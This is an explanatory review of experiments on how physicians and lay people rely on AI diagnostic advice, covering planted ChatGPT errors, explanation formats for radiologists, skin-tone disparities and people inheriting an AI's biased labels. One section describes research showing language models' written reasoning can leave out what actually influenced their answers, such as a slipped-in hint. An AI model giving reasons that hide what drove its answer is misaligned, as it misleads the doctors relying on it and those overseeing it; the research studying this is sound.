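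A better match between confidence and accuracy could be valuable, since a doctor who knows when they are unsure can order a test or refer the patient. But judging from its p-value, the correlation with text rests on only about 26 data points, probably one per physician. If so, it shows that the more confident physicians were also more accurate, but not that each physician knew which of their own answers to doubt, which is what they would need to know in a clinic.

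Specialists may get more from explanations written in the terms they use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the experiment Rosenbacke reanalysed, Chanda and colleagues found that such explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI. In a later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, accuracy was 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

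### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Xu and colleagues say in their summary that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both lay people and physicians. In the discussion, they call the result clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but their statistics are less clear.

Whether the AI's advice came before or after participants' first answer made no significant difference to their final accuracy. On the second answer, when everyone had seen the advice, accuracy differed between the two orders by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians. The evidence for an effect comes from the share of participants whom the researchers classed as deferential, meaning that they got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came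 first. Among physicians who saw text explanations, it was 19 points higher, the largest rise for any kind of explanation.

None of these increases was significant after the researchers adjusted for age, experience and other differences between participants. For physicians given text explanations, the adjusted rise was 12.1 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 28.6. That rise may be real, because anchoring would produce one, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

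The measure also counts people as deferential when they are merely wrong. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two particular images wrong and so being counted as deferential. The measure works better for lay people, who would get both wrong on their own only about 9% of the time if those images were as hard as the rest.

This problem also weakens the paper's finding that deferential people did worse without AI. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time alone, compared with 72.5% for the others. Less accurate people are more likely to make their own mistakes on both of the cases the AI got wrong, which would produce some of this difference even if nobody deferred. Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead, which may still be true.

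### Light and dark skin

Skin disease can look different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. Textbooks and training datasets contain fewer images of dark skin, so doctors and models tend to diagnose disease on dark skin less accurately. In the collection that Xu and colleagues used for training, only 13% of the images that experts had labelled by skin tone showed dark skin.

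The researchers therefore trained their models to be similarly accurate across skin tones. While the main network learned to diagnose, a second network learned to predict the patient's skin tone from the main network's internal representation. The training rewarded the main network when that prediction failed, which pushed it towards features that work on any skin. With ordinary training, the melanoma model was 9.1 points more accurate on light skin than on dark. The new method reduced the gap to 2.1 points without lowering overall accuracy.

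| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Primary care physicians | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |

In both experiments, the participants' own gap between light and dark skin narrowed when they had the AI's help, which Xu and colleagues present as a reduction in disparity. Among lay people, the gap was significant without AI and not significant with it, but this does not mean that the narrowing was significant. Among physicians, neither gap was significant, and the estimated change of 1.7 points had an interval from −5.3 to 8.7, so the AI may have narrowed their gap, left it unchanged or widened it somewhat.

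Groh and colleagues found that AI can widen such a gap even when the model is fair. Their basic model was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate on all skin tones. On the eight main diseases, it raised the accuracy of primary care physicians' first-choice diagnoses from 13% to 22%, but the gap between light and dark skin grew by a statistically significant 5 points. Since the average gain was 9 points, patients with dark skin still benefited, but less than patients with light skin. Among dermatologists, the gap did not grow significantly.

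The extra disparity must have come from how the physicians used the suggestions. Groh and colleagues think primary care physicians may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. A physician who knows how Lyme disease looks on light skin can recognise a correct suggestion there, but may be unable to tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one on dark skin. Consistent with this, physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light when working alone.

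Groh and colleagues also tested a model they made by replacing many of the basic model's errors with correct answers, so that it was right 84% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues, the gap among primary care physicians shrank with that model, much as it did in their own experiment. They conclude that a model's accuracy strongly affects whether it makes diagnosis more or less equal.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that physicians alone are right about 14% of patients with light skin and 10% of those with dark skin, and that they never give up a right answer. Their accuracy with AI is then

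own accuracy + (1 − own accuracy) × AI accuracy × acceptance,

where acceptance is the share of the AI's corrections that they adopt.

| AI accuracy | Acceptance, light skin | Acceptance, dark skin | Final accuracy, light skin | Final accuracy, dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 25% | 15% | 24.1% | 16.3% | 7.8 points |
| 84% | 60% | 60% | 57.3% | 55.4% | 2.0 points |
| 84% | 25% | 15% | 32.1% | 21.3% | 10.7 points |

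When a model is wrong half of the time, physicians have to judge each suggestion, and they judge better on skin tones they know. They can accept most suggestions from a model that is right 84% of the time without that knowledge, so they end up almost equally accurate for both groups of patients. But the last row shows that a better model widens the accuracy gap between the groups if physicians remain more hesitant about dark skin, because they reject more correct suggestions for those patients.

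Groh and colleagues found some evidence that physicians do accept more advice from a more accurate model. On images where both models made the same prediction, primary care physicians changed their diagnoses 61% of the time with the more accurate model and 54% with the basic one. The physicians did not know how accurate the models were, but they learned the right answer after every image and could see how often the AI had been right. In a clinic, a doctor may not find out for weeks, or ever, whether a diagnosis was correct.

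The balanced model in the experiment by Xu and colleagues was also less accurate than it appeared to physicians. They saw it get about 79% right because the researchers had chosen the images to produce that figure. Its real accuracy, averaged over the main diseases, was 47.8%, almost the same as that of the basic model, which widened the gap between light and dark skin. A clinic that used the balanced model on its own patients might therefore see that gap grow.

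## Physicians advised by language models that make errors

In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, one model made the diagnosis and another wrote the reasons for it. A doctor who consults a chatbot such as ChatGPT gets both from a single language model, in one continuous text.

### ChatGPT's advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors handle errors in a language model's advice. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult conventional reference sources and a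 recommendation from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which signals from the nerves fail to reach the muscles properly. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is usually fatal within a few years, and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles. The case notes contained no electromyogram, so a physician who looked for it would have had good reason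 to doubt the advice.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The preprint gives an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

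These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were right. If physicians in that group were right 90.5% of the time on the three unaltered cases, they must have been right about 62% of the time on the altered ones (54% using the adjusted difference). Some may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who did read the wrong advice were probably right less often than these estimates, though many of them must still have rejected it.

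The trial had no group without AI, so it measures how much errors hurt physicians' performance compared with perfect advice, not with no advice. An earlier trial by the same team suggests a comparison with no advice could give a very different result. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, 58 physicians averaged 71% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. If the cases in the two trials were similarly hard, physicians whose advice was wrong half of the time would still have done better than physicians with no AI, but nobody has compared the two groups on the same cases.

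The trial also does not show why physicians followed the errors. Its registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists several possible causes, including fatigue, overconfidence in technology and a feeling that responsibility is shared with the machine. The scores cannot separate these causes from one another, or from the persuasive effect of the written reasons, because no group saw the wrong diagnoses without the reasons.

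### Training as a remedy

Many medical educators hope training will teach doctors to catch such errors. *Beyond the Black Box*, for example, describes a 30-minute workshop in which junior doctors learn to check an AI's answer for internal consistency, verify it against other sources and judge whether it suits the patient. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores substantially.

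This is good evidence that a course of that kind is not enough, but the course may still have helped. As Bihorac points out, everyone took it, so the trial cannot show how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, or they might have trusted ChatGPT less and lost fewer than 14. Measuring the course's effect would require giving the same flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians.

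The team's earlier trial has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the physicians took their training before the researchers assigned them to groups, so the 28-point gain measures the effect of having the model, not of knowing how to use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, access to a language model raised the median score by only 2 points (−4 to 8), from 74% to 76%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The difference between 28 points and 2 is weak evidence that training helped, because the physicians in the 2024 trial started from a much higher score, which left them less to gain, and the two trials used different cases and models.

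Teaching physicians that language models make mistakes doesn't tell them which recommendations are wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

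If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, it would be about 15 points on each. Real errors may be harder to flag. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones, but a case that misleads ChatGPT may well mislead other models too. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The trial also combined two cues, so it cannot show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

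### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

The physicians in Pakistan all received the same kind of text, but Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues varied the kind of text in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each (2,020 assessments). Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis. The advice came from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

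They randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's response to one of three prompts:

- "Diagnose the patient" produced a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 60 words.
- A request to list and explain diagnoses produced a differential diagnosis: five possibilities from most to least likely, each with a short justification.
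- A request to diagnose the patient and explain step by step produced one diagnosis with a detailed argument for it, which the researchers call a chain-of-thought explanation.

The prompts changed the diagnoses as well as the explanations. One patient had been blind in her right eye for several years and now had a mass there and others in her liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye. The step-by-step response gave this diagnosis and cited the long-standing blindness as evidence that the disease had begun in the eye. The list of five possible diagnoses put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma.

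In the table, the ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.

| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
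| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanation made radiologists significantly more accurate than they were without AI. They were also more accurate with it than with the single diagnosis, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), or the list, by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

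The figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step explanation about as often as the single diagnosis. Most of the 7.2-point advantage over the single diagnosis came from cases where GPT-4 was right. With step-by-step explanations, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed it in at least 90.8% of those, giving at least 72.6 correct answers per 100. With the single diagnosis, it was right in 75% and they followed it in at most 90.1% of those, giving at most 67.6. These cases therefore account for at least 5 of the 7.2 points, which leaves at most about 2 for better resistance to errors.

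Radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When a diagnosis explained step by step was right, they followed it in 91% of cases if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was not. If they were using the explanation to judge the diagnosis, an incorrect one should have made at least some of them hesitate, although they might sensibly have accepted a diagnosis they already recognised as right.

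Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the advice's format from that of its accuracy. After they controlled statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. Judging from these percentages, only eight of the 20 cases were left, and GPT-4 must have been right about most of them for radiologists to do so well. This check therefore provides almost no evidence about how the formats compare when GPT-4 is wrong.

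The list had the worst result when the advice was wrong, which is surprising because doctors use differential diagnosis to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so people stop thinking of others. That would fit the melanoma case, but in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Anchoring on the first item may explain those three better. The list was also wrong more often than the other formats, and its extra errors may have come from cases with an especially tempting wrong answer, which some radiologists would have given without AI.

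The groups had only 23 to 30 radiologists each, and GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong for just four patients. The comparison with no AI is fairly convincing, but the evidence on how people respond to wrong step-by-step reasoning is much weaker.

### Advice labelled as human or AI

In 2021, Gaube and colleagues found that labeling advice as machine-written made no significant difference to doctors' accuracy on chest X-rays. Consistent labeling might still help doctors resist a language model's errors, because their attitudes could have changed since then and a consultation note in fluent prose differs from a list of X-ray findings.

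*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a newer randomised experiment with similar results. Internal medicine faculty, the senior doctors who teach at hospitals, rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a specialist had written them.

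If the AI's advice is as good as the specialist's, doctors should follow both equally often, so equal treatment is not overreliance. But the result does suggest that an "AI-generated" label will not by itself make doctors check advice more carefully. A hospital that relies on the label as a safeguard would need evidence that it changes how doctors respond to wrong advice.

Other research on ratings is mixed. In *Real-world human-LLM interactions* (2026), physicians' median ratings of answers to clinical questions were similar whether or not they knew the source. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. Lay people in that study trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. Doctors may have become less suspicious of AI between the two studies, but different questions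 and participants could also explain the contrast.

### Written reasons and the computation behind them

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. It can be medically correct without being faithful, and doctors often can't tell from a language model's explanation whether it is faithful.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through many layers of calculation that the user doesn't see. If a doctor asks why it suggested pneumonia, the model generates its answer in the same way, without retrieving a record of the earlier calculations. Its training makes the answer resemble the reasons people give for diagnosing pneumonia. The model can cite a test that nobody ordered because the medical writing it was trained on often mentions that test alongside the diagnosis.

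Suppose a language model leans towards pneumonia because a patient is 83, as the biased model in the Michigan trial did. Its written reasons might mention her fever and a shadow on the X-ray. A doctor could confirm both and still not learn that the model would have leaned towards pneumonia for almost any patient her age. The heat map in that trial at least highlighted the bones, which could have alerted doctors that the model was relying on something other than the lungs.

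The order of the text also matters, because a model that states its diagnosis first cannot have based it on reasons it had not yet written. The step-by-step explanation of the melanoma case gave the diagnosis first and then listed the findings. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps become part of the text from which the model generates its answer, so they can change the answer and often make it more accurate.

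Even then, the steps may leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers can test for this by slipping a hint into a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B but its written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is incomplete. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by the AI company Anthropic, and by James Chua and Owain Evans, as evidence that written reasoning is not always faithful. This work shows that the problem exists in reasoning models, but not how often it affects the medical advice that doctors see.

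Lack and colleagues add that users often don't see the full reasoning. A product may hide it, show a summary by a smaller model, or display only a label such as "analysing". A doctor who reads the summary can be misled in two ways, because the summary may not match the written reasoning, and the written reasoning may not match what the model did.

### Visible reasoning and deference

In the same paper, Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning can lead people to defer to AI, meaning that they give its recommendation more weight than their own assessment. Phrases such as "I initially assumed X, but on reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, which makes it natural to treat the system as something that has judgement and could be given a decision to make.

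People defer to an AI when they believe both that it can think and that it knows better than they do. Lack and colleagues attribute the second belief to computers' reputation for precision and to decades of publicity about machines that outperform experts. A doctor who holds both beliefs may let the AI's opinion replace their own weighing of the evidence, rather than treating it as one more piece of evidence. Lack and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study who, faced with an explanation that contradicted known medical facts, said "the model must know something I don't".

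The paper contains no experiment that tests this theory, and Lack and colleagues say that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Much of the evidence they cite isn't about visible reasoning. They report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, which shows how rarely people verify a convenient answer, but those summaries don't display any reasoning. They also cite a 2025 experiment on citations in AI answers as evidence that even random supporting content can increase trust. That experiment makes the theory more plausible, since people seem to respond to the appearance of justification, but it doesn't test the effect of a machine seeming to think.

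The radiology experiment comes closer to testing the theory, and it does not support the strongest version. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses no more often with step-by-step reasoning than with hardly any explanation. Their expertise may have protected them, as Xu and colleagues suggested for the primary care physicians in their experiment. GPT-4's steps also read like a list of findings, not like someone changing their mind, so they lacked some of the human cues the theory depends on.

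Lack and colleagues have stronger support for their argument that even a faithful explanation may not make people reject a wrong answer, as in the Michigan trial. They would rather have doctors rely on clinical studies of when a system works and fails, much as doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers, while allowing models to reason internally to improve accuracy. In the radiology experiment, this would have ruled out the format with which radiologists did best. But most of that format's advantage over the single diagnosis came from cases where GPT-4 was right, so radiologists might have kept much of the benefit if the model had reasoned step by step and shown them only its conclusion. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same diagnoses from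 the same model and showing the reasoning to half the participants.

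## People who repeat the AI's errors after it is gone

A hospital that discovers a systematic bias in its AI can switch the AI off, but this ends the harm only if the people who used it go back to judging cases as they did before. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments on whether people keep making an AI's errors after its advice stops.

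### An error in plain sight

Participants diagnosed an invented disease, "Lindsay Syndrome", from artificial images of tissue. Each image contained 2,500 randomly scattered squares that stood for cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and otherwise negative. For half of the participants, this rule was reversed. The share of dark cells was 80, 70, 60, 40, 30 or 20%. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded people who still could not classify five out of six samples correctly after a second round of practice.

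Some participants then classified 60 samples alone, while others saw the label "positive" or "negative" above each one. The second group thought an AI had produced the labels, but the researchers had chosen them. Fifty labels were right, and the ten on the samples with 40% dark cells were wrong. None of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had time to get used to good advice.

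These participants could always check the AI's label against the sample shown with it, whereas a doctor with an unclear X-ray may have no way to check the AI's advice. A sample with 40% dark cells has 1,500 light cells and 1,000 dark ones, and people who worked alone classified more than nine in ten of these samples correctly.

The first experiment involved 169 psychology students. Those with AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those without. The wrong labels roughly tripled the number of errors, although students still rejected most of those labels. Errors varied widely in the AI group (standard deviation 3.17), which suggests that a minority of students usually followed the wrong labels and the rest rarely did.

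Students who made more of these errors also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate. Trust may have led them to follow the AI, but they may also have rated it highly because they didn't notice that some of its labels were wrong.

### After the advice stopped

The second experiment repeated the first with 199 people online, who then all classified 25 more samples without AI. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with AI and 40 without, and half of them used the AI first. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells.

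| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, the AI group's error rate was 29 percentage points higher than the others' while it had advice and 13 points higher afterwards, so a little under half of the effect persisted. In Experiment 3, almost all of the effect persisted. The AI in Experiment 3 mislabeled ten of 40 samples, compared with ten of 60 in Experiment 2, and seeing wrong labels more often may have made the error easier to learn.

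In Vicente and Matute's study, people who first did the task alone classified 93% of these samples correctly, but then followed the AI's wrong labels as often as people who had started with the AI. The researchers had expected the unaided practice to give people more protection from the AI's errors. However, the practice was a separate phase, and nobody had to commit to an answer on each sample before seeing its label, as cognitive forcing usually requires.

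In Experiment 2, 58% of the AI group said they had noticed errors in the AI's labels, as did 81% of all participants in Experiment 3. Some of them presumably noticed a few wrong labels but accepted others.

### What participants learned from the labels

Vicente and Matute consider two reasons the errors may have persisted. People who had relied on the labels may have needed time to start paying attention to the images again, or they may have learned from the AI a new way to classify samples.

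Inattention should have caused errors on other samples too, but people made very few. The researchers also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. They counted how often people gave these samples the diagnosis that the AI had wrongly given to the 40% samples. In Experiment 3, people who had already used the AI did so an average of 3.72 times out of five, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet seen any advice. The difference in Experiment 2 was smaller (2.91 compared with 2.15) but also significant.

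These results are consistent with participants having changed their threshold. The AI labelled samples with 40% dark cells or more as positive and samples with 30% or fewer as negative. All its labels, right or wrong, fit the rule "positive if more than about a third of the cells are dark". Someone who learned this rule would misclassify the 40% samples, call the evenly split ones positive, and get nearly everything else right. They might also occasionally misclassify the 30% samples, which are closest to the new threshold. In Experiment 3, people did this 5% of the time after using the AI and almost never before.

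Learning this rule wasn't necessarily foolish, because the participants knew nothing about the disease beyond what was in the instructions and might have supposed that a diagnostic AI was based on better knowledge. Medical trainees are in a similar position when they learn what counts as abnormal from labelled examples. A specialist who has seen hundreds of confirmed cases has much more evidence to weigh against an AI's labels, so the experiments are a better guide to what happens to beginners than to specialists.

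Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the same task to 86 medical students. Students who had the AI's advice misclassified 35% of the samples that it got wrong, and still misclassified 26% after the advice stopped. Students who never had advice misclassified 1% in both phases. Using the AI also seemed to have a small lasting benefit. On the samples it had labelled correctly, students who had used it made almost no errors afterwards, compared with 2% for the others. The statistical test appears to treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many, so this difference is less certain than its p-value of 0.012 suggests.

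The AI in these experiments gave no reasons, so people can learn an error from repeated labels alone. An explanation could make the error easier to learn by stating the AI's rule, or easier to reject by showing that the rule is wrong. Researchers have studied whether gender bias in hiring persists after explained advice.

Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people in the long term, but they tested participants in the same session, minutes after the advice stopped. They also did not tell participants that the AI had been wrong, whereas a hospital that withdrew a faulty model would probably tell its doctors why. Vicente and Matute do cite some evidence from real clinicians. In a case study, Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions about blocked kidneys in children.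 Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

The simplest remedy is to tell people beforehand that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three more experiments with the same task. In the first, each of 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people online, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The last experiment also had a group that read the warning but received no advice. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples on which the AI was always wrong.

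| Experiment | Information given | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

During assistance, the general warning seemed to prevent almost half of the errors in Experiment 2 but hardly any in Experiment 3, although the wording was the same. In Experiment 1, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, but only on the second half of the samples that the AI got wrong. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, which may be good advice, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

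Vicente and Matute say in their summary that warnings reduced the transmission of bias to people. But once the AI was off, warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly in how many errors they made in Experiment 1 or Experiment 3. For Experiment 3, Vicente and Matute point out that unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never had advice, while warned people did not. This is weak evidence that warnings helped, because it doesn't compare warned and unwarned people directly.

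The results are more convincing taken together. In all three experiments, warned people made fewer errors after the AI was gone. The researchers' tests also corrected for comparing every group in every phase with every other, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experiments 2 and 3 used the same warning, and pooling their participants gives an error rate after the AI was gone of about 14% with the warning and 26% without. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 5 to 18 percentage points. A warning therefore probably reduces the errors people carry over, but it doesn't eliminate them.

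There is no good evidence that warnings also changed how people classified the evenly split samples. In Experiment 2, warned people gave these samples the AI's wrong diagnosis 59% of the time, compared with 66% for unwarned people, a difference that could be due to chance. People may have checked the samples where the image showed a clear answer, but still used the AI's rule where it didn't.

Participants could act on the warning by looking at the colours. Doctors often have no comparable check, so a warning might only make them more hesitant about all of the AI's advice. The experiments did not show this general hesitancy, since warned people were as accurate as the others on the samples the AI got right. But Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

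Overestimating the AI's accuracy also does not explain why people followed its wrong advice. The uninformed students in Experiment 1 guessed on average that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, slightly above the actual 17%.

### Physicians and a label that was wrong

Doctors usually find out whether a treatment worked, so experience might correct a false belief they have taken from an AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through an online survey platform. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with a rare disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants saw each patient's label before deciding, and learned immediately afterwards whether the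 patient had recovered.

The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers counted the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

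| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the useless drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive and thought it worked better for them, even after seeing 60 outcomes that did not support the label. Those who considered the AI reliable, or had a positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than the others. Physicians also rated the drug as moderately effective even for patients who were supposed to respond poorly.

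Some of this overrating may come from physicians misreading the question. They may have reported how often people recovered after taking the drug, not how much more often they recovered because of it. Their average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. This misreading would not explain why they rated the drug lower for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

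### How a label changes the evidence

A label can affect outcomes as well as how people interpret them. When the drug worked, physicians withheld it from 44% of the "low sensitivity" patients and only 11% of the "highly sensitive" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of each physician's 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. The label created this disparity between equally treatable patients, but a hospital that looked at these totals would conclude that the AI had correctly identified who would do well.

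When the drug was useless, both groups recovered equally often, but physicians still saw very different evidence about them. The next table shows what a physician who made the average choices would expect to see.

| Outcome | "Highly sensitive" (30 patients) | "Low sensitivity" (30 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated and recovered | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Treated, did not recover | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Untreated and recovered | 4.6 | 13.3 |
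| Untreated, did not recover | 2.0 | 5.7 |

Someone who remembers only the treated patients who got better will recall about twice as many successes among the "highly sensitive". The physician can find out that the drug does nothing only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and that group has only six or seven untreated patients. A physician who treated everyone with the label would have no untreated patients to compare them with. Confirmation bias can make this worse, because the label leads the physician to expect recovery after treatment and it is easy to dismiss recovery without treatment as luck.

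The ratings are consistent with this account. In the experiment with the useless drug, physicians who gave it to more of the "low sensitivity" patients also thought it worked better for those patients (a correlation of 0.57). But physicians who already believed in the drug may have given it more often, and Vinas and colleagues say the design cannot prove which caused which.

The physicians' deference may also have been reasonable at first. They knew nothing about the disease, the patients' histories or how well the AI had been tested, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. On a real ward, withholding a promising drug just to see what happens would also be unethical. But the physicians in the experiment left many patients untreated, so most of them had some of the evidence they needed and did not use it fully.

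The experiments don't show that the labels misled physicians because they came from AI. No group saw the same labels attributed to a human specialist, and an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among ordinary internet users. The labels might have misled physicians regardless of who supplied them. The researchers also had to rely on participants to report truthfully that they were physicians, although both the platform and the questionnaire asked.

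### Small biases that grow

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the AI's error. A real model can learn bias from people's judgements and may then pass it back to them in a stronger form. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with a biased AI made people significantly more biased than interacting with other people did. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

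Glickman and Sharot give two reasons for the difference. The first is that AI systems tend to amplify bias in their data. For example, if people call a certain kind of unclear scan abnormal 55% of the time, a model that always gives the most common answer will call every such scan abnormal.

The other reason is how people see AI. According to The Debrief, a news site, participants were less influenced when the researchers told them the decisions came from another person. Labeling the advice as human or AI made no significant difference in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, so the effect may depend on the task or on people's expertise.

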